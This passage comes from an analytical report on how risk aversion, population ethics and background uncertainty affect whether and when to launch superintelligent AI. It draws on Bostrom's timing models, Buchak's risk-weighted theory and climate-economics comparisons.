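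Waiting scores −15.5, compared with −2 for acting now, even though it ought to appeal to someone who thinks the gamble is unacceptable on any planet. The chance of reaching the other planet adds a middle outcome, extinction on both planets. This reduces the weight on utopia from 49% to about 12%, but the weight on dystopia only from 51% to about 28%. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a strong enough reason to reject Buchak's theory. It is at least a reason not to equate caution about risk with wanting to prevent suffering.

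### Other gambles in the background

Another objection is that caution disappears when we look at many gambles together. At *k* = 2, a planner refuses a launch with a 90% risk of catastrophe because launching scores 14 and holding back scores 40. But suppose four planets with equal populations each faced this gamble separately, and the planner cared about the total. Launching on all four would then score about 42 per planet, which is better than holding back. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has argued that a resolute person who considers a lifetime of decisions together will nearly always choose as if they were risk-neutral.

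In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves that risk weighting comes to agree with expected value over a long enough series of independent choices, provided one option has the higher expected value. He denies that this makes the theory redundant, because the series may have to be longer than anyone's life, and risk weighting can still disagree with expected value about rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to start a war. A launch that might kill everyone seems a clear example, since humanity could not try again after a bad result. But in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022), Wilkinson argues that people who accept evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, should be neutral about risk in moral decisions. This would weaken the case for caution.

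Uncertainty about things we can't affect can have a similar effect to repeated gambles. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, considers an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. At *k* = 2 this scores −0.25, so a cautious person would rather do nothing. But suppose the person cares about the total value in the world and is unsure what that total already is. If their uncertainty is spread widely enough, taking the gamble gives a higher chance of reaching any given total. Tarsney calls such an option stochastically dominant. Under Buchak's theory, a dominant option is always better, so the cautious person must take the gamble. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a very wide range of attitudes to risk, provided the gamble is small compared with the background uncertainty.

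The AI gamble is large. Suppose that, compared with holding back, a launch offers a 10% chance of gaining 1,360 years per person and a 90% chance of losing 40, so the expected gain is about 3.8 times the expected loss. One of Tarsney's theorems guarantees that launching dominates holding back if the probability density of the background total never changes by a factor of 3.8 or more within a range of 1,400 years per living person, or about 11 trillion life-years. Someone who cares about every civilisation that might exist in the universe could be that uncertain about the background total, but someone who counts only people now alive could not, because how long those people live depends on the launch itself.

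Tarsney also proves that dominance is harder to achieve when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. In Pettigrew's model, almost all the expected value comes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of a future worth 10¹⁹ happy years, so background uncertainty would have to be far greater than in the standard case before a cautious person had to favour survival.

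## How do risk attitudes change the best time to launch?

If safety research can make superintelligence less dangerous, waiting to launch it lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people now alive will die before the launch. The best launch date balances these two dangers, so it isn't obvious whether a cautious attitude to risk favors launching earlier or later.

Caution about one's own life hardly changes the best launch date, because someone who dies of cancer during the wait loses the same 1,400 years as someone who dies in an AI catastrophe. But a planner who especially wants to avoid losing everyone at once counts the death in the catastrophe as worse, and may wait ten years longer.

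### What another year of waiting is worth

Bostrom's timing model keeps the two death rates from his simple model, *m*₀ (1/40 per year before launch) and *m*₁ (1/1,400 per year after a successful launch). It adds a risk of catastrophe that starts at *p*₀ and falls with continued safety work to *p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.95), or about 0.051.

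With a launch after *t* years, a person can expect to live another

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years.

The first term is the number of years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Take the earlier example, in which the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. Waiting another year brings a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has an even chance of success, which costs about 1.25% of a long life. The fall in risk is worth about 2.6%, so waiting pays at first. As the launch gets safer, there is less risk left to remove, and dying early means missing a better chance. The gain and the loss balance when

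*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

In this case the right-hand side is 32%, and the risk falls to that level after 8.8 years. Launching then gives a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching today and 713 for launching in 20 years.

The starting risk affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to launch. If the risk started at 80%, it would be best to wait 18 years and still launch at a risk of 32%. If it started at 30%, already below 32%, it would be best to launch today. The speed of safety progress affects both the wait and the risk at launch, as the table shows for a starting risk of 50%.

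| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom points out that very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and only a short wait is needed if it is fast. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's published table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but an online commenter noticed that his formula gives 31.4.

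### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom's two-phase model separates the time before anyone has a system capable enough to launch (Phase 1) from any deliberate pause afterwards (Phase 2). In Phase 2, researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. His scenarios use illustrative guesses for the yearly rate at which the risk falls: 70% for the first three to four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. The model keeps his main values for discounting, quality of life and curvature.

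In one scenario, a capable system is five years away. The risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, reaching 39% when the system arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to 20%. At the earlier 5% rate, a pause of that length would have lowered it only to 36%.

If society could also shorten Phase 1, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip all five years of it, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. Most of his scenarios support the pause unless the risk is already low, but the case for hurrying is less robust. For example, if the starting risk in the same scenario is 80%, the best plan uses all five years of Phase 1 and then pauses for 2.2 years.

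Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from safety tests. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, and a new test follows each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The best plan is then to launch after good results and wait after bad ones. Compared with a fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. Testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

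### Caution about one life or about everyone

The following calculation is this report's own. It simplifies Bostrom's basic timing model by ignoring the years before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk (unrelated to Buchak's risk function) and *p* the risk of catastrophe on the launch date. A person alive today gets the long life with probability

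e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*).

The logarithm of this probability peaks on the same date and is easier to work with. Waiting lowers it at the rate *m* and raises it at the rate *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*), so the best date comes when

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *m*/*r*.

When a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, this puts the launch after about 8 years, when the risk has fallen to 33%, which is close to the full model's answer.

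Now suppose the person is cautious in Buchak's sense and squares the probability of the good outcome. The date that maximizes the probability also maximizes its square, so the best launch date stays the same. The same is true if they cube the probability. Curvature over life-years doesn't change the best date either, because it affects how much the long life is worth but not the chance of getting it. The cautious person may still be less willing to launch at all.

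A planner responsible for billions of people sees the two dangers differently. The planner can predict almost exactly what share of the population will die during the wait, so those deaths involve no uncertainty about the total. Only the catastrophe does. A planner who applies Buchak's rule to total well-being therefore raises only the chance of a successful launch to the power *k*, and maximises

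e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The best date now comes when

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *m*/(*k*·*r*),

where *k* is the strength of the planner's aversion to the common risk, and *k* = 1 means neutrality.

| *k* | Best wait | Risk at launch | People now alive who live to see the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 33% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 14 years | 25% | 71% |
| 2 | 18 years | 20% | 63% |
| 3 | 25 years | 14% | 54% |
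| 5 | 34 years | 9% | 43% |

Moving from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 cuts the risk of extinction by 13 percentage points, but at the model's death rate, about 1.5 billion more people die before the launch. Each person's chance of getting the long life falls from 55% to 51%, so everyone alive would have better prospects with the earlier date. Someone who accepts ex ante Pareto can't appeal to these people's interests to justify the extra ten years of waiting.

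Aversion to inequality has the opposite effect and favors an earlier launch, because a long wait followed by a successful launch leaves some people with 1,400 years and others with only a few. Under Fleurbaey's rule with the square root, the right-hand side becomes 2*m*/*r*, and the best launch comes after about three months, at a risk of 49%. For the additive ex post prioritarian, who is equally averse to both kinds of spread, the best launch stays at eight years. The same is true for the ex ante prioritarian if everyone faces the same death rate.

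The ten-year delay at *k* = 2 also depends on steady safety progress. With the rates from the two-phase scenario above, the simplified model gives a pause of 1.3 years at *k* = 1 and 1.9 years at *k* = 2. By then, the burst of progress is over and the risk is close to the level a planner with *k* = 2 will accept. A planner with *k* = 3 pauses for 6.3 years.

### Why Bostrom's curve adds only a little

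Bostrom found that curved utility lengthens the best delay only modestly. With his discount rate and quality weights, and an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 6.7 years for a risk-neutral person, 8.4 years at γ = 0.26, and 9.0 years at γ = 0.35. Waiting 8.4 years instead of 6.7 lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%.

His formula handles the two dangers differently, so this result is not further evidence that caution within a life has little effect on timing. He first averages over ordinary deaths to get expected life-years for a successful launch and for a failed one, then applies the curve to those two figures. The curve therefore penalises the risk of catastrophe but not a person's risk of dying during the wait, which makes it work like the planner's aversion to a common risk. In the simplified model, a curvature of γ used in this way has the same effect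 on timing as *k* = 1/(1 − γ), so 0.26 corresponds to a *k* of only 1.35.

The next table compares the two ways of applying the curve, again for a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. The figures are this report's calculations and include the years before the launch, but no discounting or quality weights.

| Where the curve applies | γ | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8.8 years | 32% |
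| The years each person actually lives | 0.26 | 9.2 years | 31% |
| The years each person actually lives | 0.5 | 9.9 years | 30% |
| The average, after allowing for ordinary deaths | 0.26 | 12.9 years | 26% |
| The average, after allowing for ordinary deaths | 0.5 | 17.8 years | 20% |

So the effect Bostrom finds is modest because he uses low values of γ. If his curve describes an individual's attitude to their own lifespan, even those modest delays are mostly too long. If it describes society's attitude to a shared loss, γ should not be based on evidence about how individuals value their own life-years.

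### How fast people really die

The planner's formula depends only on the ratio *m*/(*k*·*r*), so halving the death rate *m* has the same effect as doubling *k*. The model's death rate is about three times today's, so the best launch time for most people is later than the model implies.

A better approximation is a population with ages evenly spread from birth to 80, in which everyone dies at 80 if nothing changes. The average person still has 40 years left, but the death rate among people alive today starts at 1.25% a year and rises as they age. The best wait is about 15 years at *k* = 1, with a launch risk of 23%, and about 24 years at *k* = 2, with a launch risk of 15%. This more realistic pattern of deaths adds seven years to the wait for a neutral planner, nearly as much as doubling *k* did before.

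Medical progress would also make the best launch date later. Bostrom imagines a treatment that within five years cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. By contrast, if powerful but unlaunched AI made the world more dangerous, perhaps by helping people make biological weapons, the case for waiting would be weaker.

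### If waiting does not make the launch safer

The case for every delay so far depends on safety work lowering the risk. If the risk never falls, it is best to launch immediately or not at all. In Bostrom's basic model without safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, but never to launch at 99%.

Suppose the 50% risk is equally likely to fall by 5% a year or not to fall at all, and the planner must choose a launch date without learning which is true. In the simplified model, the best wait drops from 8 years to about 4 months at *k* = 1. At *k* = 2 it drops from 18 years to 10, when the overall risk is still 40%. Aversion to the common risk still delays the launch by about a decade, but the delay achieves much less. A planner who could see after a few years whether the research was working would do better than one who committed to either date in advance.

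A pause could also increase the risk, and Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. For example, development could move to less careful companies or countries, or chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump once it ends. He thinks a pause is safest when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that any such lead is now only a few months, far less than the waits in most of these tables.

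### Can faster progress be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general argument for speed. It starts with a model in which the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk then depends on how long society spends at each level. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% yearly risk, society has a 61% chance of surviving it if it lasts 50 years and a 78% chance if it lasts 25. Speeding up may therefore lower the total risk even if it raises the risk this year.

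If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and going faster can't make it more likely. If the risk does fall, going faster brings the safe period closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that growth itself could make the future safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Growth has this effect only if utility is curved enough over consumption. High curvature made Jones's planner reluctant to risk extinction for growth, but in this argument it is part of the case for growing faster.

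Trammell and Aschenbrenner note two limits to the argument that matter for superintelligence. First, it holds only if all the technologies that affect risk speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology, and speeding up that other technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero. Second, they distinguish the risk of being in a dangerous state from the risk of making a dangerous transition. If developing a technology is a single gamble with fixed odds, developing it sooner changes only the date of the gamble. For transition risks in general, they find that speed has an ambiguous effect.

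Bostrom's launch is a gamble of this second kind, with odds that improve over time as safety research progresses. Rushing makes the launch less safe if that research mostly takes time, but reaching capable systems sooner loses little safety if the research mostly depends on studying them. This is why, in Bostrom's two-phase model, hurrying through Phase 1 can be best.

The simplified formula can also include a yearly risk *e* that something else destroys civilisation first. If a successful launch would end that danger, the best date comes when

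*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*m* + *k*·*e*)/(*k*·*r*).

With *e* at 1% a year, the best waits fall from 8 and 18 years to about 4 and 10. The planner's aversion to losing everyone at once now counts against waiting as well as against launching, though at *k* = 2 it still favours the later date. If only humanity's survival mattered, ordinary deaths would not count, and the background risk of extinction would be the only reason not to wait, as in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021).

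### Would the launch ever come?

The commenter who noticed the error in Bostrom's table also worried that a rule that counts only living people might postpone the launch forever. Suppose the best date in the model is three years away. A year later, the average person alive still has 40 years left to live, so the best date might again be three years away, and so on.

In Bostrom's basic model this doesn't happen, because the risk falls during the wait. If it starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, it is 47.5% after a year, and the best remaining wait is 7.8 years instead of 8.8. The launch still comes when the risk reaches 32%, whoever is alive at the time. The planner's rule with *k* = 2 is equally stable, because its target risk of 20% doesn't change.

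Postponement is a real but limited problem in the population with evenly spread ages. A neutral planner today would choose to launch in 15 years. By then, newborns will have replaced the people who died, and the new population will be younger than the survivors of the old one, so a planner who counts everyone then alive will want to wait a little longer. If planners keep revising the date, the launch comes after about 18 years instead of 15. At *k* = 2, it comes after about 30 years instead of 24. The delays end because each further year of safety work leaves less risk to remove.

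Bostrom describes two ways in which a launch might never happen. First, people often give far more weight to immediate dangers than to distant ones, so they might sincerely plan to launch in ten years and then put it off again when the day comes. Second, power might always belong to people who are neither very old nor very ill and who would gain from waiting. By the time they were old or ill enough to want a launch soon, a healthier group would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more worried about it if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the date. Such a body might also be the only one able to enforce the 18-year wait that a planner with *k* = 2 would want.

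## Do risk attitudes matter more than whose lives count?

An 18-year wait looks long to a planner who counts only people now alive. If the planner also counts people not yet born, the best wait can be several times longer, whatever the planner's attitude to risk. This fits the usual view of the AI debate that the main question is whose lives count and attitudes to risk are secondary.

The usual view is right about timing but unreliable about whether to launch AI at all. If AI mainly brings wealth, the curvature of utility matters far more than whether future people count. If it brings longer lives, counting future people makes little difference when curvature is low but an enormous difference when it is high.

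### Astronomical waste

The usual picture owes a lot to Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that every delay in developing technology wastes resources that could support huge numbers of good lives in space. But extinction would destroy the whole of a very long future, and a delay loses only a small part of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of its value, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a ten-million-year delay. Safety therefore outweighs speed on the impersonal view. Bostrom still cites this result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which takes the person-affecting view. He had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal view as well, but set that aside for future work that "might never get done".

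In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case for speed on people alive today, who would gain from faster medical progress and greater prosperity. He thinks nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years, and that people would reject such long-range reasoning if someone used it to justify a war. He also thinks the argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies better to an asteroid than to AI, because an asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, while AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build their own civilisation.

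Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He also believes that the risk is very low and that pausing would hardly reduce it, so his support for acceleration doesn't rest only on his view of whose lives count.

### Why numbers alone settle nothing

If extinction has a value of zero, the acceptable-risk threshold for a single choice between launching and never launching is

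1 − (value without AI) / (value with successful AI).

Jones uses this formula, and the size of the population cancels out of it. Suppose that for each living person there were a thousand future people who would also get 40 years without a launch, 1,400 years after a successful one and none after a catastrophe. The stakes would be about a thousand times larger, but the threshold would still be 97.1%. Future people change the answer only if their ratio of years without a launch to years after a successful one is different.

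The highest acceptable risk of extinction could be very different, depending on how longer lives affect the number of births. Consider a civilisation that will last a million years unless the launch destroys it. People live for 73 years without AI and for 1,400 years after a successful launch. If the same number of people are born each year either way, the population eventually becomes 19 times as large, and the highest acceptable risk is 94.8%. If the population stays the same size instead, one-nineteenth as many people are born and the total number of life-years doesn't change, so no risk of extinction is acceptable.

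Diminishing value within a life widens this gap. At γ = 0.26, the threshold with constant births is 89%. With a constant population, even a perfectly safe launch would cut the total value of the future by more than half, because one life of 1,400 years is worth less than 19 lives of 73 years.

A successful launch might also make life better or civilisation safer. If it made every year twice as good, the threshold for a constant population would rise from zero to 50%. If it cut other extinction risks from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, a civilisation with no other limit on its lifespan could expect to last 10,000 years instead of 1,000, and the threshold would be 90%. An impersonal planner can therefore be nearly as willing to launch as a person-affecting one, but only because the launch would improve lives, help civilisation survive or increase the population.

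### Curvature against concern for the future

Jones's model allows a numerical comparison. He lowers the rate at which later years lose weight and recalculates the thresholds for an AI that brings infinite consumption. Without AI, that weight falls by 2% a year under his usual assumption ("main rate" below) and by 0.55% a year at the lower rate.

| γ | Wealth only, main rate | Wealth only, lower rate | Mortality also halved, main rate | Mortality also halved, lower rate |
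|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

When AI brings only wealth, curvature matters more than the weight given to future generations. Raising γ from about 1 to 3 lowers the threshold for acceptable risk from 93% to 2.6% at the main discount rate. Giving the future more weight at γ = 2 lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1%. More weight lowers the threshold because ordinary growth would make later generations rich without AI, so they would gain little from a launch but lose everything in a catastrophe. The threshold approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero.

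Halving mortality reverses the effect of giving the future more weight, which at γ = 2 now raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. The death rate is part of the rate at which later years lose weight, so cutting it by half a percentage point lowers that rate from 0.55% a year to 0.05%. A constant benefit lasting forever is then worth 2,000 years at full value (1/0.0005) instead of 182 (1/0.0055). One minus the ratio of 182 to 2,000 gives a threshold of 91%, before any gain from consumption. At the main rate, the same fall in mortality raises the total only from 50 years to 67.

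However, the 91% figure depends on extra births. Jones holds the birth rate per person constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. His example with a constant number of births gave a limit of only 50%, though it still supports his general point that long-term concern can favour a launch. If the population stayed the same size, the gain from longer lives would disappear.

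Lower discounting is also an imperfect test of whose lives count, because Jones's welfare function includes people born later at both rates. A more direct test, which Jones does not run but his formulas allow, leaves out everyone born after the launch decision. The figures here keep the lower discount rate and assume a birth rate of 1% a year, equal to the death rate without AI. At γ = 2, leaving out future people raises the wealth-only threshold from 3.1% to 6.2% and lowers the threshold with halved mortality from 91% to 36%. So a planner with this curvature who counts future people should accept less risk from an AI that brings only wealth, and much more from one that lengthens lives and enlarges the population.

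### If AI systems replace humanity

Barnett's replacement argument changes a different part of the calculation, the value of the catastrophe. Suppose later generations would enjoy a million life-years for every person now alive, whether or not anyone launches AI, and the present generation's longer lives come on top of that. Let *a* be the value of a civilisation of AI systems as a fraction of the human one it replaces. Launching is better if

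*x* < 1,360 / [1,400 + (1 − *a*) × 1,000,000].

| Value of the AI civilisation compared with the human one | Acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14% |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 57% |
| Equal | 97.1% |

If the two civilisations are equally valuable, the long-term future cancels out and only the present generation's stake remains. But Barnett's argument requires their values to be very close to equal. If an AI civilisation were worth 99% as much as a human one, the threshold would still be only 12%, because 1% of such a long future is worth more than seven times as much as the longer lives of everyone now alive.

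Risk attitudes matter a great deal here because nobody knows how valuable an AI civilisation would be. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth nothing, perhaps because the systems have no experiences, or twice as much as human civilisation. Its expected value then equals that of human civilisation, so a risk-neutral planner who counts everyone would accept a 97.1% risk. A planner who applies Buchak's rule to total well-being with *k* = 2 would accept only about 0.14%, although both planners count the same beings and have the same beliefs. That is as low as the risk a risk-neutral planner would accept if the AI civilisation were certain to be worthless. Replacing humanity doesn't change expected value in this example, but the possible loss is so large that even a moderately risk-averse planner finds the present generation's gains too small to justify the gamble.

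Barnett could reply that such far-off consequences should carry little weight because they are so hard to predict. Discounting them for that reason would bring back the person-affecting answer and would also remove most of the impersonal case for launching, including the gains from a larger or safer civilisation.

### Waiting for humanity's sake

Whose lives count matters most for timing. Binder's model, mentioned earlier, asks when a launch gives humanity the best chance of surviving, both the launch itself and everything else that might destroy it first. It assumes that a successful launch ends those other dangers. If they carry a constant yearly risk *e*, and safety work shrinks the AI risk *p* at the rate *r*, humanity survives with probability

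e^(−*et*) × (1 − *p*).

The best date is when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *e*/*r*. This is the rule given earlier for people now alive, except that the background risk of extinction replaces their death rate.

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 64 years, which lowers the AI risk at launch to about 2%. Only a fifth of the people now alive would still be alive at launch, and each person's chance of getting the long life would fall from roughly 55% under the eight-year wait to 19%.

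The planner's aversion to losing everyone at once does not change this date. Extinction while waiting and extinction at launch are both common risks, so a planner with *k* = 2 squares the whole expression, which still peaks after 64 years. For people now alive, the same aversion delayed the launch only because deaths during the wait were separate risks.

The best wait depends on the background risk, rising to 108 years if the risk is 0.01% a year and falling to 22 years if it is 1%. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, take the 0.1% figure from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, and concede that there is little, if any, empirical basis for choosing a number.

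In Barnett's example of a bad trade, ten years of delay would cut the AI risk from 10% to 9%. At the present death rate, about 630 million people would die during the delay (Barnett says nearly a billion), so it would be bad overall for people now alive. The lower AI risk would raise humanity's chance of survival by 1.1% in relative terms, but ten more years of a 0.1% annual background risk would lower it by 1.0%. The delay is therefore only just worthwhile even on the impersonal view, and a slightly higher background risk would make it a mistake.

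Suppose a planner values a successful launch today partly for the long lives it gives people now alive and partly for humanity's survival after them. With a 0.1% background risk, the best wait is about 9 years if humanity's survival makes up 10% of that value, 17 years if it makes up 40%, and 53 years if it makes up 90%. Giving humanity's survival 40% of the weight has the same effect as raising *k* from 1 to 2 for a planner who counts only people now alive.

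The next table shows the effect of changing each assumption alone and then both together. The thresholds come from Jones's model with infinite consumption, the lower discount rate and a birth rate of 1%. In that model, the cautious planner has a γ of 3 instead of 1.01. For the waits, the background risk is 0.1% and the cautious planner has a *k* of 2 instead of 1.

| Choice | Existing people, less cautious | Existing people, cautious | Everyone, less cautious | Everyone, cautious |
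|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk, wealth only | 93% | 2.1% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Acceptable risk, mortality also halved | 95% | 34% | 99% | 91% |
| Best wait | 8 years | 17 years | 64 years | 64 years |

Caution matters far more than whose lives count in the top row, and far less in the bottom row. In the middle row, either being less cautious or counting everyone is enough for a planner to accept a risk above 90% from launching. The threshold is low only for a cautious planner who leaves out future people.

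### Comparing populations of different sizes

So far, an impersonal planner has added up everyone's well-being. Extinction changes how many people ever live, and a sum is only one way to compare populations of different sizes. *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2015) describes a well-known problem with the sum, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with excellent lives, the sum ranks some much larger population higher, even if its members have lives barely worth living.

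One response is to set a critical level, the well-being at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. A critical-level utilitarian subtracts this level from each person's well-being before adding up the total. A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but leads to another unwelcome result, the Very Sadistic Conclusion. A large enough population of people whose lives are worth living but fall below the critical level ranks as worse than a population of people with terrible lives.

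A critical level also raises the risk that is acceptable in exchange for longer lives. In the earlier civilisation with a constant population, longer lives added nothing to the total, so the acceptable risk was zero. It rises to 26% if the critical level is a life of 20 good years, and to 53% if it is 40. The critical level is subtracted once for each life, so a few long lives are worth more than many short ones with the same total length.

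Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a family of rules that separate inequality aversion from caution about risk and make the value of numbers explicit. For a population of *n* people, including everyone who has ever lived or will live, one form of the score is

*V* = α(*n*) × (*E* − *c*₀).

Here *E* is the equally-distributed equivalent introduced earlier, and *c*₀ is the level above which enlarging a population of equally well-off people is good. The weight α(*n*) rises with population size, but more slowly. The planner averages *V* over the possible outcomes. If α(*n*) has an upper limit and *c*₀ is zero, the rule avoids both the Repugnant and the Very Sadistic Conclusions.

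In the example below, 100 billion people have lived or are alive today, each with a well-being of 1 whatever happens. Another 900 billion will follow unless a launch kills everyone. Their well-being will be 1 without AI and 2 after a successful launch. The weight α(*n*) is *n*^β and *c*₀ is zero. At β = 1 with no inequality aversion, the rule is total utilitarianism, and at β = 0 it ranks populations by their average.

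| Weight on numbers | No inequality aversion | Square root | Minus one divided by well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 50% | 49.6% | 47.6% |
| β = 0.5 | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| β = 0 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |

Inequality aversion barely changes the threshold. It makes the richer future slightly less attractive, because that future puts later people further ahead of earlier ones. The weight on population size can change the threshold completely. If only the average counts, extinction leaves the world as good as not launching, so the planner risks nothing by launching. A positive *c*₀ also makes extinction less bad. At β = 1 with no inequality aversion, raising *c*₀ to 0.5 lifts the threshold from 50% to 67%.

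Caution about risk has a larger effect than inequality aversion. An additive ex post prioritarian who adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being would accept a risk of only 29% in this example. Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule uses the same square root but adds no such caution about outcomes, and it allows a risk of 49.6%.

### People who might not exist

Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, treat a future person who might have either a good life or a bad one as two possible people, each with some probability of existing. They rank all possible people from worst off to best off and give less weight to the better off. A person's weight falls as e^(−δρ), where δ sets how much priority the worse off get and ρ is the expected number of people ranked below that person.

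Asheim and Zuber's rule is closely related to Buchak's. If exactly one person exists whatever happens, it becomes a form of rank-dependent expected utility, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. But it adds no extra penalty for extinction. If everyone who might exist would be equally well off, the planner cares only about the expected number of people, so an even chance of 20 billion people or none is as good as 10 billion for certain.

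Stronger priority for the worst off can make a planner more willing to risk extinction. Suppose a successful launch would double the well-being of all future people, and only their interests count. With almost no rank discounting, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 50%. It rises to 62% if the highest-ranked person gets only 37% of the lowest-ranked person's weight when nobody launches, and to 86% if the highest-ranked person gets less than 1%. People who never exist have no place in the ranking, so the planner doesn't count them as badly off. Reducing the expected population also loses relatively little value, because additional people receive less and less weight.

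Asheim and Zuber argue that planners can ignore individual attitudes to risk because climate policy mostly affects the kind of world future people are born into. This argument is reasonable for distant generations but fits the AI gamble less well, because the people facing the launch already exist and have prospects of their own. Asheim and Zuber also acknowledge that their rule can lead planners to change their minds, because its rankings depend on what might have happened but did not.

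### What happens when both vary

In a climate economics study, Méjean and colleagues vary both inequality aversion and the value of population size. They compare continuing past emissions trends with limiting warming to 3°C or 2°C. They assume that the probability of extinction is at least 0.1% a year and rises with each degree of warming above the first. Future people count no less merely for living later, although they are less likely to exist.

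In this model, the planner scores each policy by applying a curve to people's consumption, with curvature set by η, then multiplying the average result by the total number of people who ever live raised to the power β. The score is total well-being when β = 1 and average well-being when β = 0. The table shows the policy with the highest score, including damage from warming.

| Extra yearly extinction risk per degree | Average, η = 1 | Average, η = 2 | Average, η = 4 | Total, η = 1 | Total, η = 2 | Total, η = 4 |
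|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2°C | 3°C | Past trends | 2°C | 3°C | Past trends |
| 1 in a million | 2°C | 3°C | Past trends | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2°C | 3°C | 3°C | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |

If warming doesn't affect the risk of extinction, the value of population size is irrelevant and inequality aversion determines the policy. Stronger aversion favours weaker policies because future people are richer in the model. If each degree of warming adds a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction, a total utilitarian chooses the strictest policy at every level of inequality aversion, while an average utilitarian's choice still depends on that level. If each degree adds a risk of one in 10,000 a year, both choose the strictest policy at every level.

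For views between average and total utilitarianism, the effect of η can reverse as η rises. At β = 0.1 and an extra risk of two in a million, the best policy is 2°C when η is 1, 3°C when it is 2, and 2°C again when it is 3 or more. The published version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020), attributes the reversal to two opposing effects. A higher η reduces both the loss from cutting the present generation's consumption and the gain from a lower risk of extinction, and either can fall faster.

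The results also depend on the time horizon. With a 0.1% yearly risk, the model has to cover at least 10,000 years, because a shorter period can leave out enough of the benefits of cutting emissions to make continuing past trends look best. A planner who judged AI over a single century could similarly undervalue safety work that permanently lowers the risk of extinction.

The climate comparison has only three policies, so it can miss large changes in value that don't change the ranking. Its curve over consumption represents only inequality aversion, and the planner averages the resulting scores over outcomes without any additional risk aversion. Méjean and colleagues suggest separating risk aversion from inequality aversion next, to see which affects the choice of policy more.

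## How strong should the aversion be, and whose attitude should count?

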